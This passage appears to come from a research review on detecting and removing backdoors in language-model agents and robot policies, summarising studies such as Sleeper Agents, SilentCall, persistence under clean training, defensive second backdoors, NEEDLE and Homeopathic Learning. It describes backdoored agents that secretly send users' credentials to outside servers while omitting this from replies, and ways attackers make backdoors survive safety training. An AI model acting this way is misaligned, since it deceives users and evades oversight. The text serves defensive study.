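Another weakness of ReAgent is that it compares instructions only after the task is complete, when the rows are already gone. Only its step-by-step check can stop an action before it runs. ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to judge its own behaviour. Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor leaves the model's judgement intact, but an attacker who trained the model could have tampered with that too, so a separate model would be a safer judge.

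Goal replacement should be the easiest case for this method, because reasoning about a different task would produce an instruction very different from the user's. BEAT's household agent may write notes about carrying a knife to a sofa when the user asked it to clean. But this is a guess, because the ReAgent tests covered only added actions and a biased choice of product.

### Added actions that slip through

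An added action is most likely to escape detection when it fits the user's request. In the shopping tests, the user asked for shoes and the backdoored agent always bought the same brand. Li and colleagues name this as a case that ReAgent struggles with, because the purchase matched the instruction. ReAgent still caught between 52% and 90% of these purchases, often because the brand's name appeared in the reconstructed instruction. Shopping also had the most false alarms, probably because ReAgent treated such small additions as suspicious.

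An agent can also omit an added action from its reply to the user. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send the user's login details to an outside server when triggered, while still doing the requested work. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. They learned this silence from the training data. An unpoisoned version of the model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. Anyone monitoring an agent therefore needs to check its tool calls as well as its replies.

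Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's calls in two stages. A small, fast classifier rates every call before it runs, and a language model then reads the conversation around the calls rated most suspicious and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut that share to 1.73% without missing an attack. This improvement supports the earlier argument, made about filtering training data, that a monitor has to consider the request as well as the action.

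The perfect detection rate was measured on only one malicious command, repeated in thousands of conversations, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others. The false-alarm rate is 1.73% per call, and agents make many calls. If the calls were independent, a job with 30 legitimate calls would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

Even a perfect version of this monitor would miss the biased translation agent, because the user's request justifies every call. To notice the bias, a developer would have to compare the agent's choices over many requests with those of an agent known to be clean.

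## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer who distrusts a model can try to train the backdoor out of it instead of waiting for an alarm. This would be fairly easy if they knew the trigger, because they could show it to the agent many times and train the agent to carry on with the user's task. When they don't know the trigger, they have to change how the agent responds to something they can't show it.

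### Further training on ordinary tasks

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. Their main backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next, which increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. They tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. Matsuoka concludes that developers can't depend on further training to remove a backdoor, but notes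 that the experiment doesn't estimate how many released models are malicious.

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks also failed to remove the backdoor from the shop agent in *Malice in Agentland*. The training raised task success by about ten percentage points, but attack success was still 99.6% afterward.

The training method explains why. The agent attempts each task several times, and actions from better-than-average attempts become more likely. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ (1 for completing the task, 0 otherwise) and the average is $\bar r$, the weights change roughly in proportion to

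$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid \ell_i, h_{i,t}, o_{i,t}).$$

Every observation in this sum comes from a run without the trigger. Two agents that behave identically in such runs earn the same reward, even if one of them leaks data whenever the trigger appears, so the reward doesn't favour the harmless one. The weight changes may still disturb the backdoor, but only by accident. Adding tasks that contain the trigger wouldn't be enough, because this agent can leak data and still finish its task. The reward would also have to penalise unauthorised actions.

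Supervised fine-tuning can do more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three coding models a backdoor that made them send a project's stored credentials to an outside server. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean coding traces followed by reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of 100 triggered tests in which the model wrote the attacker's command.

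| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. With the trigger in the first of its possible positions, the largest model's backdoor activation rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though six extra cases in 100 could be chance. The attack on that model was also poorly hidden, because planting the backdoor had cut its score on a set of real coding problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop most users would notice.

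Attack success fell much more during fine-tuning than in *Malice in Agentland*, where the clean training used either a low learning rate or data the model had already seen. But an attacker can make the backdoor last longer. After Zhan and colleagues refined the seven-billion-parameter model for this purpose before release, attack success was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. As in INFUSE, the attacker had no access to the developer's data.

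### Planting a second backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) studies a less direct approach, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. The hope is that this training also removes the unknown backdoor, which could happen if the two depend on the same parts of the network.

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, as a tool-using agent for simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. Each backdoor paired a trigger with an action. The four types of trigger were the user's city, a block of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The seven actions included transferring money, deleting files and emailing an outsider. In the researchers' example, the agent returns to the user's request afterwards, so the backdoor adds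 an action rather than replacing the agent's goal.

The agent was also trained on the poisoned traces to write a fixed phrase, just before acting, saying that it had noticed the trigger. This let the researchers measure whether the agent recognized the trigger separately from whether it acted on it. They required the defender's backdoor to use a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's, because a real defender would not know the attacker's trigger or action.

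The table shows how adding the defender's backdoor affected the attacker's, before any attempt to remove the defender's through training.

| Outcome | Effect of the attacker's trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Sets off the old action in under 5% of runs, and the agent announces it in fewer than half | 56 |
| Partly kept | Sets off the old action in roughly 5% to 50% of runs | 10 |
| Kept | Sets off the old action in at least half of runs | 15 |
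| Rerouted | Sets off the old action in at most 5% of runs, but the agent still announces it in at least half | 19 |
| Not classified | The defender's own backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |

According to the appendix, the first step erased the attacker's backdoor in 56 of the 100 experiments in which the defender's backdoor worked, or 49% of all 115 experiments. The abstract gives the rate as about 56% across 115 experiments. The 56% figure is more useful, since a defender can test their own trigger and try again if it doesn't work. It may be slightly too high, because in some of the "erased" cases the attacker's trigger still set off the defender's action without the announcement.

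The source of the poisoned traces seemed to matter more to a backdoor's survival than the type of trigger or the kind of action, neither of which reliably predicted it. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived well and planted them again using traces from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's training erased four of the five. Something about how the first teacher carried out the tasks had apparently made its backdoors more durable, but five cases are too few to identify what it was.

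### When the old trigger sets off the new action

One of the rerouted pairs illustrates the mechanism Huang and colleagues propose. The attacker's backdoor makes the agent email an outsider when the user is in a certain city, and the defender's makes it delete a file when the user is in a second city. In both sets of traces, the agent first writes the same phrase, announcing that it has found a special location.

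Planting the second backdoor therefore gives the agent many new examples in which that phrase comes just before a deletion. When a user in the first city makes a request, the agent still recognises the city and writes the phrase. A language model's next words depend on what it has just written, and its latest training followed this phrase with a deletion. In a full takeover, the agent deletes the file and never sends the email. If the trigger affects the action only through the phrase, then

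$$P(\text{new action} \mid \text{old trigger}) \approx P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{old trigger})\cdot P(\text{new action} \mid \text{phrase}).$$

The defender's training has raised the right-hand factor without lowering the one before it.

Rerouting was often incomplete. The old trigger set off the new action in at least half of runs in only eight of the 19 cases. Six of those eight were among the ten pairs whose triggers were of the same type and so shared a phrase, and two were among the other nine. In the remaining cases, the agent usually announced the old trigger but carried out the new action in less than half of runs, and sometimes in none.

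The shared phrase would also explain why no backdoor was fully kept when both triggers were of the same type, the clearest pattern in the results. But the researchers added the phrase for measurement. An attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, since anyone reading the logs could spot it. The pattern may not hold for backdoors that produce no such phrase. A defender wouldn't know which trigger type to match, but could try one of each.

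If the defender stops after the first step, rerouting is only as safe as the action they chose. Huang and colleagues describe the defensive backdoor's response as harmless, but they took the actions for it from the same list of attacks. A real defender could choose an action such as writing a line in a log, which would then show that a trigger had been rerouted.

### Training the second backdoor away

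In the last step, the defender trains the agent on traces that contain the known trigger but show the agent doing only what the user asked. After this training, the attacker's backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the traces instead showed the agent announcing the known trigger and then declining to act on it, the attacker's backdoor fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The known backdoor disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and worked 1% to 2% of the time in the others. Training on the first kind of trace lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points.

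These figures only partly support the claim that the procedure clears the backdoor almost completely. The 40 runs over-represent models in which the first step had already stopped the attacker's backdoor from persisting, so there was often little left to clear. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the procedure with the same amount of ordinary clean training. Half of the traces that planted the defender's backdoor were clean, and clean traces alone removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. The defender's backdoor may therefore not have caused some of the clearing.

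Other work gives mixed support for the idea that removing one backdoor weakens another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that this can happen in language models, and proposes planting and removing known backdoors as a kind of vaccination. It also warns that attackers could design backdoors that affect a network's internal activity differently from the ones defenders practise on. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes training image classifiers to ignore alternative triggers that were found to activate an existing backdoor. Attack success stayed above 95% for three of four attacks on one set of images.

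Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside one repaired agent. They used a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes the model more likely to write. The trigger, an internet address, had originally set off a money transfer. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers. Afterwards, words from a harmless reply dominated the last layers, but trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest candidates.

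This evidence doesn't quite establish the researchers' interpretation that the agent remains aware of the trigger. Before the repair, the same words were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, right up to the final layer, so their presence afterwards doesn't show that the agent can still tell the attacker's address from any other. A better test would compare the repaired agent's activity on both kinds of address. Another would check whether a little poisoned data restores the backdoor faster than it could be planted in a clean model.

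### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors so that at least one survives. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors and then added a defender's backdoor. This erased 28 of the attacker's 78 backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when each model had just one. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly kept.

Training the defender's backdoor away again further weakened the attacker's, bringing it below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. The researchers then assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Training directly against that trigger always removed its backdoor, and also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models.

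That 87% overstates how safe the whole model would be, because an attacker needs only one working backdoor. If each of three other backdoors had an independent 87% chance of disappearing, all three would disappear about 65% of the time. The actual failures were concentrated. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address did the least to remove the others, and in one model a backdoor triggered by French requests still worked every time afterwards. A defender who finds one trigger should therefore keep looking for others.

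### Methods that need the trigger

The repair method in *TMT* produced some of the best results for robots, but it requires scenes with the trigger in them. It starts with two copies of the backdoored model. The first copy stays fixed, and its movements in a scene without the trigger serve as the correct answers. The second copy learns to make those movements both in that scene and in a matching one that contains the trigger. If $o$ is the view without the trigger, $\tilde o$ the view with it, $\pi$ the fixed copy and $\pi_\psi$ the one in training, the method minimises the average of

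$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2.$$

The left term preserves normal behaviour, and the right term teaches the robot to move as if the trigger weren't there. BEAT used similar pairs of images to plant a backdoor, but its two images called for opposite actions rather than the same one. The table shows how often the robot completed the user's task on LIBERO's long suite, in per cent.

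| Attack | No trigger, before → after repair | Trigger present, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 → 91.8 | 0.0 → 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 → 94.6 | 0.4 → 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 → 94.4 | 0.0 → 95.5 |

The researchers call these results preliminary. The method has the advantage of not needing a clean model for comparison, but a defender must already know what to remove in order to build the matching scenes. If a detector flags a run, a developer might be able to find the trigger object by taking objects off the table one at a time until the robot behaves normally, and then use that object for the repair.

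Contrastive unlearning also uses pairs, but it estimates the trigger from the training data. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (November 2026) assume the defender has poisoned examples or can reconstruct them. In their tests, an existing detector called CUBE grouped the training examples and flagged small, tight clusters as likely poison. They took words or sentence patterns that were unusually common in those clusters as the estimated trigger. The method then inserts that trigger into clean texts and trains the model to give the same answer, with similar internal activity, whether or not the trigger is present.

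An older method, gradient ascent, simply trains the model to be wrong about the attacker's answer, and this can produce something like rerouting. Suppose a classifier gives label $k$ a score $z_k$ and a probability $p_k$, and the attacker's label is $y^*$. In terms of the scores, a step of size $\eta$ that increases the error on a poisoned example makes the changes

$$\Delta z_{y^*} = -\eta\,(1-p_{y^*}), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k \quad (k \ne y^*).$$

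The step makes the attacker's label less likely and every other label more likely, most of all the one that was already second. It doesn't favour the correct label, so the trigger can end up producing a different wrong answer. Chapagain and colleagues measured this by comparing the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained on clean data alone. Their method beat the best alternative in 30 of 45 settings, but in one of those 30 its accuracy was still 31.7 percentage points below the clean model's. They tested only text classifiers, and someone who downloads a finished agent wouldn't have the training data that the method needs.

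NEEDLE, from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), requires the most information, because the defender must know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt. But it needs no poisoned data, no clean copy of the model and no further training. It compares the network's average activity with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction $b$ in each of the middle and later layers, then edits the weights so that the layer no longer writes anything along $b$.

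Simply deleting $b$ made a model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. If the columns of $R$ are four such refusal directions and $W$ is a matrix of weights, the main edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction $b$ that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. Subtracting along $u$ brings the output along $b$ to zero and leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. In one test, deleting $b$ alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, while the complete method raised it by 5.8.

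Across six attacks, NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on one four-billion-parameter model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on another. Fine-tuning on clean examples left the average at 69% and 65%. Even fine-tuning with the known trigger inserted into ordinary prompts left it at 29% and 30%. NEEDLE was weakest when the backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests, because that behaviour is hard to separate from the refusals it is meant to preserve.

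Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a second step after a scanner has recovered the trigger. That could work if the trigger is a fixed phrase of the kind Microsoft's scanner can find. They tested it on chat and code-writing models with fixed backdoor responses, so it is unclear whether a replaced goal, which an agent pursues over many steps, would also depend on a single direction in each layer.

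### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can make the poison more effective, although developers often treat it as a safe way to dilute whatever might be wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, in response to prompts that all contained the same first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt contained the name, and none if it didn't.

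Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone also produced no German. The effect also isn't limited to hidden signals in numbers. The researchers taught a small image classifier to label handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. The patch made it misread only 9.8% of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

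Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the network can link the planted habit to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change in the weights, and the habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the trigger as the best explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the habit that appears when a question contains the trigger is

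$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean ones are added. These percentages are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match isn't an independent test.

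A backdoor's strength depends on both the kind of clean data and its proportion to poisoned data. Replacing all of the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, while replacing half only weakened the effect. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all or none were. More clean data doesn't always help an attacker, since in the robot experiments at a 1% poisoning rate, clean recordings mostly counteracted the poison. But the clean LIBERO recordings also provided the contrast that enabled GoBA's model to single out the planted box.

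This undermines one way developers can check a suspicious batch of data, by training a small model on that batch alone and looking for bad behaviour. The small model could behave normally even if the batch would create a backdoor when included in the full dataset. The finding doesn't show that clean fine-tuning strengthens an existing backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single round of training. They also tested broad habits such as answering in German, and no experiment has yet looked for the same effect in an agent that learns to carry out an attacker's task.
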